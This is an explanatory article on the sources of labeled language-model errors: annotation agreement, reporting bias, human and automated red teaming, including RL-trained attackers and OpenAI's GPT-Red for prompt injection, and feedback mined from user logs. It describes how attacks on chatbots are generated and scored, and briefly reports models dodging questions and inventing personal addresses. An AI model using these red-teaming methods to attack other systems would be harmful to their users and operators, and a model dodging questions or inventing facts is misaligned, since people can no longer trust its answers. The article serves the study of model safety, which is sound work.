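# Where labeled examples of model errors come from and what each source misses

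## What a labeled error is and how its source shapes a dataset

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods, write code with security holes, or help with things they should refuse. Developers train models on examples of these errors to make them rarer, and train separate models to catch them. Both require labeled errors, which are outputs marked as wrong. Developers get them from people who attack the model on purpose, users who complain, and paid specialists. They also deliberately damage good answers, ask models to write bad ones, and collect the model's own failures on tasks that a program can check. These sources differ in price, accuracy, and the errors they contain, so a model trained on one source may get no examples of a mistake that is common in another.

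### Input, output and label

A negative example consists of an input, a model's output for that input, and a label that marks the output as an error or as the worse of two outputs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from work at OpenAI. The input was a request for a Python function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's output checked whether the file's path started with the name of that directory. The label was a comment explaining that this check is insecure because an attacker can use a symbolic link or give another directory a similar name. A directory called "/safedir_private", for instance, would pass the check.

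Without the comment, the same function is an unlabeled bad output. Server logs mix many of these with good outputs, and a developer can infer little from the absence of a complaint. Bekker and Davis's survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) compares this to medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but not the ones a patient does not have. Even explicit approval can be wrong. McAleese and colleagues ran a critic, a model trained to point out errors in another model's output, on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, reviewers confirmed a serious one in 24% of cases. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without the critic's help, the figure was 6%.

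A prompt that invites an error becomes a negative example only after a model has answered it and a person or program has judged the answer. A model may fail on the request for the file function and then handle it safely on the next attempt.

The label can take several forms. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback on generated text by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, defines feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a verdict, a score, a ranking or a written comment. The word "positive" can be confusing here because in statistics it means the thing one is looking for. In Bekker and Davis's terms, an error would therefore be a positive case, and a "false positive" is a correct output that somebody flagged as wrong.

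### What negative examples are for

A labeled error can be used as the rejected half of a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training on such pairs makes a model more likely to produce answers like the chosen one. The label only compares the two answers. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and that both answers may be right or both wrong. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Lambert also describes pairs made by changing the prompt. The developer asks a model twice for a short poem about a goldfish, once with the instruction to start each sentence with the letter g and once without it, and then files both poems under the stricter prompt. The poem written without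 the instruction is marked as rejected, though it is a good answer to the prompt the model received.

Developers also use negative examples to train other models, such as reward models and detectors. A reward model scores outputs, and developers use those scores to train another model. A detector flags bad outputs or inputs; it may be a trained classifier, a probe that reads a model's internal activity, or a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt. To train their critic, CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues sampled several critiques of each answer, had contractors rate them, trained a reward model to predict the ratings, and then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Most of the answers contained a bug whose location the contractors already knew. When the researchers left those answers out, the critics did much worse, probably because contractors agreed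 less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check against.

The last use of labeled errors is to test detectors. A developer keeps some labeled errors out of training and measures a detector's recall, the share of those errors that it flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that are really errors. Missing labels can make precision look much lower than it is. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested how well GPT-5 detected factual errors in short sections of chatbot answers to medical questions. They first counted a section as an error only if every initial annotator had marked it, which left six errors in 1,339 sections and gave GPT-5 a precision of 2%. After medical experts ruled on the disputed sections, its precision was 90%. The 90% is somewhat too high, because GPT-5's own flags helped decide which sections the experts reviewed, and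 new runs did less well. Still, a team with only the first set of labels would have rejected a useful detector.

### Natural and constructed errors, on-policy and off-policy examples

A natural error is one that a model makes while trying to do the task, whereas a constructed error is one that a rule, a person or a model makes on purpose as a negative example. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of benchmarks for detecting hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported), adds a category in between. In this category, researchers withhold the text needed to answer a question and collect whatever the model makes up. These errors are natural by this definition, because nobody inserted them, but withholding the text makes them more frequent than in ordinary use.

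A model's performance on inserted errors can be a poor predictor of its performance on real ones. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tested how well models locate false details in long image captions. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored 0.64 out of 1 on errors that the researchers had inserted and 0.10 on real ones. The models ranked in much the same order on both, so the inserted errors were still useful for comparing models, but not for predicting how many real errors any of them would find. *HalluPeer* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its detector, trained only on errors planted in peer reviews of scientific papers, found all 20 genuine errors in a set of 1,161 conference reviews, but with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate counts whole reviews, it means about 250 false alarms.

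The other distinction is whether the output came from the model that the developer is training or monitoring (on-policy) or from elsewhere (off-policy). Lambert notes that practitioners use "on-policy" loosely and include data from the current family of models. The two distinctions are independent. A wrong date from another company's chatbot is a natural error but off-policy. If a developer asks its own model for a wrong answer, the result is constructed but on-policy. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a fixed set of responses cannot in general reveal how risky a model is in use, because the model's own responses follow a different distribution. However, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports cases in which on-policy examples did not make better training data.

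### Four questions for every source

The source of labeled errors affects whether the labels are right, which errors the dataset covers and in what proportions, how much a usable example costs, and how long the examples stay representative of the errors the model makes.

The usual check on labels is to have two people label the same outputs and see how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, so researchers report kappa:

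κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When errors are rare, kappa can be low even when people agree on most labels. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed on 92.6% of labels, but kappa was 0.067 because nearly everything was labeled "correct". Some researchers therefore also report an adjusted figure, 2pₒ − 1, as *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) does for physicians who marked answers correct or incorrect. For 92.6% agreement, the adjusted figure is 0.85.

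For negative examples, though, a low kappa can still indicate a real problem. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two people each mark 5 of 100 answers as errors, and their marks overlap on only one. They agree on 92 answers, and kappa is about 0.16. But they disagree on eight of the nine answers that at least one of them marked, and those nine are the ones that would go into the dataset.

People can also agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines 900 answers to factual questions. Many benchmarks label such answers by comparing them with a short reference answer, and "hallucination" can then mean either "not in the reference" or "false". An answer that gives the right city and correctly adds the river it stands on is a hallucination only in the first sense. Two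 human annotators who judged falsehood reached a kappa of 0.81. When the prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4's kappa with the human labels was only 0.02 to 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. On one set of 300 answers, it wrongly labeled 144 as hallucinations and missed no real errors. When the prompt asked whether the answer was false, its kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.78. Claude Opus 4.7's results hardly changed between the two prompts, so developers cannot assume that a strong model will interpret an ambiguous instruction as intended.

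The time needed to label an error varies widely with the task. Annotators for *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) needed about six minutes per case, while the contractors of McAleese and colleagues took around fifty to review one piece of code. Not all of the resulting data is usable, and Lambert expects buyers of preference data to discard a good part of the early batches. Each new model also makes somewhat different mistakes from the one before, so a collection can become outdated while a team is still working out how to train on it.

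### The selection formula

The question of coverage has more structure. For any source that finds errors, as opposed to making them, the share of error type k in the resulting dataset follows

shareₖ ∝ fₖ × mₖ × nₖ × lₖ

where f is how often the model makes that error, m the chance that the source meets it, n the chance that someone then notices it, and l the chance that whoever noticed it labels it an error. Dividing each product by the sum over all types turns the products into shares.

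The formula is an application of a result that Bekker and Davis set out for partly labeled data in general:

f_labeled(x) = (e(x) / c) × f_all(x)

The distribution of labeled cases equals the distribution of all cases with each case x weighted by e(x)/c, where e(x) is its chance of getting a label and c is the average chance. For model errors, e is the product m × n × l. The labeled errors are a fair sample if e is the same for every error, but it seldom is. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation and gives the example of security blocklists, which tend to hold the widely known types of malicious data. Bekker and Davis describe a common pattern in which the cases that look most normal are the least likely to get a label; in a language model's output, those are the plausible errors.

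Each factor can be small for a different reason. McAleese and colleagues kept only responses that were at least half Python, so m was close to zero for a bug in any other language. Noticing was low in Cecil and Freedman's study, where a single initial annotator caught only about 20% of the factual errors that later reviewers confirmed. Tone also affects whether annotators notice errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers marked factual errors in 2.6% of the most assertively worded outputs, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. The last factor depends largely on instructions. Cecil and Freedman told their initial annotators that checking references was not part of the task, so an annotator who wondered about a citation could move on and still be following the instructions.

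An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort a dataset. Suppose that in every 10,000 conversations a chatbot gives 10 rude replies, states 60 plausible false facts and writes 30 subtle code bugs. Users see all of these errors, so m is 1, and the "noticed and reported" column combines n and l.

| Error type (invented numbers) | Errors per 10,000 conversations | True share | Noticed and reported | Expected reports | Share of reports |
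|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude reply | 10 | 10% | 20% | 2.00 | about 60% |
| Plausible false fact | 60 | 60% | 2% | 1.20 | about 36% |
| Subtle code bug | 30 | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15 | about 4% |

A developer who took the reports at face value would conclude that this chatbot's main problem was its manners. Collecting more reports would not correct that impression, because ten times as many conversations would produce reports with the same proportion of each type of error.

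If the developer knew the reporting rates, it could correct the distortion by dividing each count by its rate, which gives back 10, 60 and 30. Usually nobody knows the rates. Even with known rates, each bug report would have to stand for 200 bugs, so a few odd reports could change the estimate a lot. No weighting can recover a type of error that is never reported. The formula also treats all errors of one type as equally visible, but in practice people find the obvious ones first. McAleese and colleagues say their natural bugs were easier for people to spot than the inserted ones because a person had already caught each natural bug once. The result in Bekker and Davis also assumes that every label is correct, whereas a real dataset includes good answers wrongly marked as errors.

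None of these chances applies to constructed errors, because the builder decides how many of each type to write, for example making half of them wrong dates. The builder also knows where each error is, so nobody has to notice it. But a type that the builder did not think of will be absent from the dataset, however often the model makes it. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) used a strong model to write faulty code completions of four planned types, and it lists real mistakes that the plan leaves out, including off-by-one errors, where a loop or an index misses by one. A builder can compare the mix with a sample of the model's own errors, though somebody first has to find those errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) made this comparison for multiplication mistakes and found nearly all of the model's errors among its artificial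 ones.

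## Red teaming: errors found by people and programs that look for them

Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find and record its failures. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for people who modeled the Soviet Union's behavior. In AI, the term covers a wide range of activities, and when Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six exercises and 104 research papers in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, they found no agreement on what red teaming includes or how to judge its success.

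Red teamers are more likely than users to notice a model's errors because they are looking for them. A user who wants a working program or a piece of advice runs into errors along the way and often misses them. For red teaming, the weak point in the selection formula is instead m, the chance that anyone tries an input that leads to the error.

Red teaming also differs from testing on a fixed list of prompts, because an attacker reads each reply and adjusts the next message to it. The two methods can give different results for the same model. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had found with fixed prompts that showing a model some examples of good behavior made its output much less toxic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people attack such a model in conversation, and report in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that it was no harder to get harmful replies from it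 than from a model without the examples. They suspect that the fixed prompts were less adversarial.

### Anthropic's 2022 collection

Ganguli and colleagues published a dataset of 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker wrote down a plan and then talked with an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns, trying to "make the AI behave badly". Workers received a list of some possible topics and instructions to be creative, but no definition of "harmful".

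At every turn the worker saw two replies from the model and marked the more harmful one, which produced a preference pair. Because a language model's output varies between samples, showing two replies also gave the worker twice as many chances to catch a bad one. At the end of the conversation the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

The researchers trained language models on the pairs to predict which reply a worker would find less harmful. This produced a preference model, which is a reward model that learns from comparisons. The pairs came from the 17,739 attacks on one model with 52 billion parameters. A model can look harmless by refusing everything, so they also trained the preference model on separate comparisons of helpfulness.

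The researchers then used the preference model to build two kinds of safer assistant. One generated 16 replies, scored them all and showed the worker only the two least harmful. The other was trained to produce such replies directly through reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to earn higher scores. Workers found the assistant that picked from 16 replies the hardest to attack, though the researchers believe this was partly because it dodged questions. Larger versions of the assistant trained with reinforcement learning were more resistant, according to the preference model's scores. But they had been trained to raise those scores, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

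The pairs need to be used carefully as negative examples, because many of the replies marked "more harmful" were probably harmless. Workers marked one at every turn but rated only about 35% of their attacks as successful. A developer who wants actual errors has to rely on the final ratings, which apply to whole conversations and do not show which reply contained the error.

### What the crowdworkers missed

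About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so the dataset of nearly 39,000 conversations mostly records what those workers thought of trying. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which encouraged repetition. Some saved time with a template, asking for an insulting term for one thing after another and changing the first letter each time. Ganguli and colleagues found that the most prolific workers had not distorted their comparison of models, but that check does not measure whether the errors themselves are varied.

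The dataset has some obvious gaps. The models were trained partly on Python code, but the researchers observed no attacks that involved writing code. Staff who tested the models informally also found a successful type of attack that the dataset lacks, asking the model to play a malevolent character. The researchers could have told workers that attacks involving code were allowed, but they kept the instructions open to avoid limiting people's creativity. They say they do not know the right balance between specific and open instructions.

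Reviewers sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and nonviolent wrongdoing such as lying. Among these, attacks about nonviolent wrongdoing succeeded relatively often, possibly because they were subtler. The number of attacks on a topic is therefore a poor measure of how weak the model is on that topic.

Time limits have a similar effect to pay. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to stay with risks where failures were easy to find, while specialists with months to work explored other risks in more depth. But according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most employees who do red teaming know little about linguistics, history, law or ethics. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues that tests for stereotypes should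 include members of the stereotyped groups, who know the stereotypes best, and warns that the work may harm them psychologically. Even so, all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied revealed harmful behavior, including some that more systematic tests seem to have missed.

The labels in the Anthropic collection are also uncertain. Three reviewers re-rated each of the 1,000 sampled attacks. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. The yes-or-no figure rose to 0.55 without the attacker's rating, so attackers seem to have judged their attacks a little differently from the reviewers.

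Some of the disagreement probably arises because people differ about what counts as hate speech or dangerous advice, and 69 of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed dealt only with such disputed harms. Some also arises because workers lack the knowledge to judge a reply. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a worker who asks for instructions for making a weapon may be unable to tell whether the answer would work. In a group of 916 attacks that tried to extract personal information, the assistant invented some of the addresses it gave, so labeling those replies as privacy leaks would record the wrong error.

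### Programs as attackers

In automated red teaming, one model writes attacks, the target model answers, and a third model or a classifier scores the answers. Developers can keep the high-scoring exchanges as negative examples and use the scores to train the attacker. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) generated 110,592 attacks in three training runs, nearly three times as many as in Anthropic's collection. Each successful attack could become a preference pair, with the harmful answer rejected and a short refusal chosen.

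The training method makes it likely that the attacker will repeat itself. Tava's attacker wrote 16 attacks for each forbidden goal, and each attack earned a reward r of 1 if it worked and 0 if it failed. The attacker then learned from each attack in proportion to its advantage:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attacks work. The average reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the successful attacks more likely and the others less likely. The advantages are the same whether the four successes are different ideas or one idea in four wordings. When all 16 attacks work, every advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't train the attacker to find anything new. The only part of Tava's setup that discouraged repetition was a weak penalty for drifting away from the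 original model.

Tava measured the narrowing by converting each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computing the average distance d between attacks on the same goal:

diversity retained = (sum of d over all goals, trained attacker) / (sum of d over all goals, untrained attacker)

After 24 updates, the three runs had retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of the original diversity, while the share of first attempts that succeeded against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. Diversity fell unevenly, and in two runs it first rose well above its starting level, so a short experiment could have suggested that diversity was increasing. The test covered only 26 goals, and Tava chose when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the reported confidence intervals less trustworthy. Still, the three runs ended with similar diversity, and the experiment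 reproduced a pattern from earlier work.

That earlier work, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, and the defender then did poorly against other kinds of attack. The paper suggests that the narrow range of attacks may be the cause. If so, the defender's many negative examples were not varied enough.

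Rewarding the attacker directly for variety sometimes works. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a language model to propose many different goals, then rewarded the attacker for attacks that differed from its past attempts. The resulting attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a similar reward improved both success and diversity in some runs but made others collapse.

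The evidence is mixed on whether success and diversity must conflict. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found that the more successful of its trained attackers also produced more diverse attacks, although an untrained model was slightly more diverse than the best of them. *RedTopic* (2025), by contrast, found that across existing methods, the topics of attacks became less varied as success rose. Both results can be true, because variety in wording differs from variety in topic. *RedTopic* describes a method that explicitly rewarded varied words and sentences but still covered few topics. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) similarly worried that many entries in large prompt collections may differ by only a few words. Someone collecting errors needs variety in the model's bad answers, which varied prompts may not provide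 because many of them can lead to the same answer.

The scoring model also limits which errors an automated attacker learns to find. Training rewards the attacker for any answer the scorer labels a success, including answers the scorer misjudges, and never for an error the scorer cannot detect. Feffer and colleagues note that automated exercises often rely on classifiers trained on older collections of offensive replies, which contain only certain kinds of offense. The new data then have the same gaps.

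### People and programs compared

In most recent comparisons, automated attacks succeed more often than manual ones, though the studies compare different things. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts to break AI systems, made by 1,674 users across 30 challenges on a public platform run by the researchers' security firm. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

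"Automated" here means that a person ran a script. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the same person also worked on the challenge by hand. Users chose their own methods, so those who wrote scripts may already have been more skilled or determined. Scripts also allow many more tries, and fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded. One user made 37,698 attempts. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who worked by hand succeeded about five times faster than those who used scripts.

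A much larger gap appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI described GPT-Red, an in-house model that attacks the company's other models. According to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-Red's main purpose was to protect GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text a model reads so that it obeys them instead of its user. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Appen, a data-labeling company with an interest in human work, points out that these figures come from one set of predefined scenarios for a single type of attack. The figures are strong evidence that a program can beat people once someone has specified the goal, but they don't show whether programs or people are better at thinking of new goals.

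There is no neutral way to rank human and automated red teaming in general. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that human contestants range from experts to beginners, and that an automated attempt takes far fewer resources than a human one.

A high success rate also doesn't show whether people and programs find the same errors. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) provides indirect evidence that the errors they find partly differ. Its automated system succeeded in 75% of cases with only attack methods devised by people, in 78% with only methods it had proposed itself, and in at least 82% with both. Combining the two sets of methods would have added nothing if they had worked on exactly the same cases. The overlap was still large, since each set alone worked in most cases.

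People still seem better than programs at finding errors that depend on culture or context. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper on image generators, starts from this view and uses prompts written by people as seeds, which an automated system expands into a larger set. Human knowledge guides the expansion, so the larger set still depends on who wrote the seeds.

### Whether hunted errors make better training data

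Researchers studied this question before chatbots became common, mainly on tasks with a single right answer. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform where people write inputs to fool a model and see its answer immediately. Other people then check whether the model was wrong. After each round, researchers can retrain the model on the new examples and let people attack it again.

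The examples in this research differ somewhat from the negative examples discussed so far because researchers train the next model on the difficult input and its correct answer, without using the wrong output as something to avoid. The results are therefore more directly relevant to choosing which inputs to collect than to deciding how to use bad outputs.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups and asked them to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. Workers in two groups tried to fool a question-answering model, either BERT or ELECTRA, and earned a $0.15 bonus for each question that succeeded. The third group wrote questions without a model. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

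Training on the adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial tests. On one of them, a third model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. On 12 datasets from other sources, training on ordinary questions usually gave better results, and for BERT the results were significantly better on nine of the 12.

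The researchers also made one dataset only from questions that had fooled BERT and another from a random selection of all the questions the same workers had written to fool it, including those that failed. The random selection usually made better training data. On a set of biomedical questions, BERT answered 23.5% exactly right after training on the questions that had fooled it, 30.3% after training on the random selection, and 35.1% after training on ordinary questions. A team that keeps only its successful attacks may be discarding useful training data.

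Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with only 50 of the 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT. The model was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus for fooling it avoided them. The questions that fooled BERT are a sensible record of its weaknesses, but they include few of the easy cases that a model trained only on them will also need to handle.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of collecting data for longer. The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Over 20 rounds, one group of workers wrote sentences without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model retrained after every round. For the final comparison, experts wrote about 1,000 new test sentences without trying to fool any model.

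For the first four rounds, training on ordinary data gave the best results. By the end, training on sentences aimed at the changing model led to 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data. Sentences aimed at the unchanging model also beat ordinary data by the end, though by less. All three groups wrote the same number of sentences, so part of the benefit seems to come from having a model to fool, even an unchanging one. As the researchers repaired each weakness in the changing model, workers had to look for another, and their sentences became more complex and more varied than those in the other groups.

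The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues used models that never changed to collect data, and in their main comparison they trained only on the new questions. Wallace and colleagues began with a model that had already learned the task from large ordinary datasets, and they added everything workers wrote that passed a check, including sentences that had not fooled the model. Their test was also closer to the training data, because it used the same ten paragraphs. Repeated attacks gave better coverage of this familiar material, but none of the three collection methods had an advantage when they tested the final models on outside datasets.

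Both experiments used models far smaller than today's chatbots, but the defender's poor results against unfamiliar attacks in *Learning to Attack and Defend* fit the same pattern. OpenAI's results with GPT-Red are more encouraging. SiliconANGLE reports that failures under direct prompt injection fell to a sixth of the rate of the company's best production model four months earlier. That is a large improvement against the kind of attack used in training, but it doesn't show how much the model improved against other kinds. Kiela and colleagues' 2021 advice to mix adversarial examples with ordinary ones and to test on both still seems sound.

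### Errors that nobody provokes

Anthropic's researchers could identify role-play and attacks on code as missing because they already knew about both. Any type of error that neither they nor the workers had imagined would be missing too, and no one could point it out. A list of known risks can direct attackers to neglected areas, and Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining such a list with open-ended attacks. But when reviewers sorted the attacks by topic, "Other" was a common label even though they had 20 topic labels to choose from.

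Red-team datasets also reveal little about how often a model makes errors in ordinary use. If a model gives bad financial advice after an attacker spends four turns steering it there, that is little evidence of how often it gives bad advice to someone who simply asks about a pension. The share of attacks that succeed depends on the attackers' skill and persistence, so it doesn't estimate the error rate in ordinary use either.

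Some harmful outputs follow requests that look innocent. *Bridging the Scale Gap* covers such requests to image generators and warns that the resulting failures disproportionately affect users from underrepresented communities. A red team can search for these cases, but its members first have to guess what other people would ordinarily ask. Users who make those requests for their own purposes encounter the failures without looking for them.

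## User reports: errors noticed by the people using the model

Users run into a model's errors about as often as it makes them, so m in the selection formula is close to 1. These errors occur naturally in the deployed model, and collecting them costs little because users notice them for free. The weak points are noticing (n) and labeling (l).

Users indicate errors by pressing a button such as a thumbs-down, writing a report, or reacting within the conversation, for example by correcting the model or repeating a request. These reactions are called implicit feedback because the user is trying to get a better answer rather than rate the last one.

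### Buttons and written reports

A thumbs-down labels one particular answer, so a developer can immediately store that answer as a negative example. But it doesn't record the reason, which may be a false date, a refusal or the answer's length. It also doesn't include a better answer, so the developer has only half of a preference pair and must either generate the other half or use a training method such as KTO, which learns from single answers labeled good or bad.

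Users can explain what went wrong in a written report, and developers also use such reports for testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes OpenAI's results on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 also has a section on user-flagged cases. These tests probably favor the newer model somewhat, because the prompts were chosen from cases an earlier model got wrong. The set therefore includes many prompts that earlier models fail on and few that only the new model fails on.

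An incident report is a written account of harm, or a near miss, involving an AI system. Someone sends it to the developer or a regulator, or adds it to a public collection such as the AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news stories. These reports can cover consequences that appear only after a conversation has ended. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, notes that a person who acts on the model's advice and later regrets it may never return to say so. But an incident report exists only if harm occurred or nearly did, and somebody traced it to the model and was willing to describe it. Many accounts also lack the exact prompt and answer, and without those they can suggest new tests but can't yet serve as negative examples.

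### How developers extract implicit feedback

Researchers commonly sort negative reactions into four types. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) and *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) both use this scheme. The examples below come from the sorting model's instructions in the second paper.

| Type of reaction | Example | What the developer learns |
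|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | The answer missed the request |
| Pointing out an error with a correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | What is wrong and how to fix it |
| Pointing out an error without a correction | "That is incorrect" | Only that something is wrong |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | The user has a doubt, which may be unfounded |

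To find these reactions, a developer gives a language model the whole conversation and definitions of each reaction type. The model skips ordinary user messages, such as new questions, and returns the rest with their types. The answer just before each reaction becomes a candidate negative example. Sometimes the user is complaining about an earlier answer, so this method labels the wrong output.

The types in the table are not defined consistently across papers. Liu and colleagues define asking for clarification as requesting information that the answer left out, while the instructions of Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe it as expressing doubt or asking the model to check its answer, so the two papers' counts of this type are not comparable. Sorting messages is also error-prone. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini search complete conversations, 61% of the messages it marked were really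 feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback that people had identified. Two human labelers reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message was feedback and 0.60 on its exact type.

Some systems combine several signs of dissatisfaction. *TRACE* (2026), which analyzes conversations with AI agents, gives each sign s a weight w and multiplies it by the detector's confidence that the sign is present:

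c = the largest value of wₛ × confidenceₛ

*TRACE* gives explicit signs, such as a thumbs-down, a weight of 1.0 and implicit signs a weight of 0.8 or 0.5. It investigates a conversation further if there is an explicit sign or if the largest product of a sign's weight and confidence is at least 0.7. An implicit sign with a weight of 0.8 therefore needs a confidence of at least 0.875. Signs with a weight of 0.5 can never trigger an investigation, even together, because their scores are not added. *TRACE* also treats an abruptly ended session as an explicit sign, although a user who has found what they wanted may leave just as suddenly.

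It is also possible to train on the user's message without sorting it. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares how likely the model finds each word of its own answer with and without the user's reply in view:

signal = log P(word, given the prompt and the user's reply) − log P(word, given the prompt alone)

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier words in the answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence beginning with "YES", and objects. Given the objection, "YES" is still a reasonable start, but the words after it become unlikely. If the probability of one of those words falls from 0.5 to 0.005 (invented numbers), its signal is about −4.6, and training makes the word less likely. This turns a complaint about the whole answer into labels on particular words. The method depends on the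 model understanding the complaint and on the complaint being justified.

### How much feedback the logs contain

Liu and colleagues labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Thirty-four came from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs, and 75 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many users were comparing models. Feedback was common, especially later in a conversation, though praise was rare. In the LMSYS data, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, compared with 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onward. In WildChat, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86.

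These figures overstate how much feedback an average log contains. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier dataset already known to contain feedback. Satisfied users also tend to leave, so something is more likely to have gone wrong in a conversation that reaches a fifth message.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, got a very different result in WildChat conversations. The model they used classified 82% of 10,000 follow-up messages as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two papers define feedback. Liu and colleagues count a request to label the y-axis of a plot as feedback, since it implies that the first plot fell short. Peng and colleagues told their model to look for explicit criticism or approval and to treat an ordinary follow-up as neutral. Changing this one instruction can give a developer several times as many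 negative examples from the same kind of log, many of them answers that were merely incomplete.

### Whether complaints improve models

To test the value of complaints, Liu and colleagues took prompts whose original answers had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, once after seeing the complaint and once from the prompt alone. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind.

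On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, answers written with the complaint in view were better training data than answers written without it in three of four comparisons and about equal in the fourth. On WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users, they were worse in all four. The largest gap was for Mistral trained on WildChat data, which scored 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without them. It scored 56.2 when trained on new answers to randomly chosen prompts. Using praise and complaints directly as labels with KTO raised Mistral's WildBench score from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat data but lowered Vicuna's from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data.

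Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that complaints are useful and that the usual way of measuring improvement hides this. Without training a model, they asked a large model (Gemini-3-Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) to revise answers with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, then checked whether each revision had resolved the issue. In a separate test, it picked the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The researchers used 1,000 real complaints and 2,000 answers to difficult prompts. A model had deliberately damaged those answers and written matching complaints.

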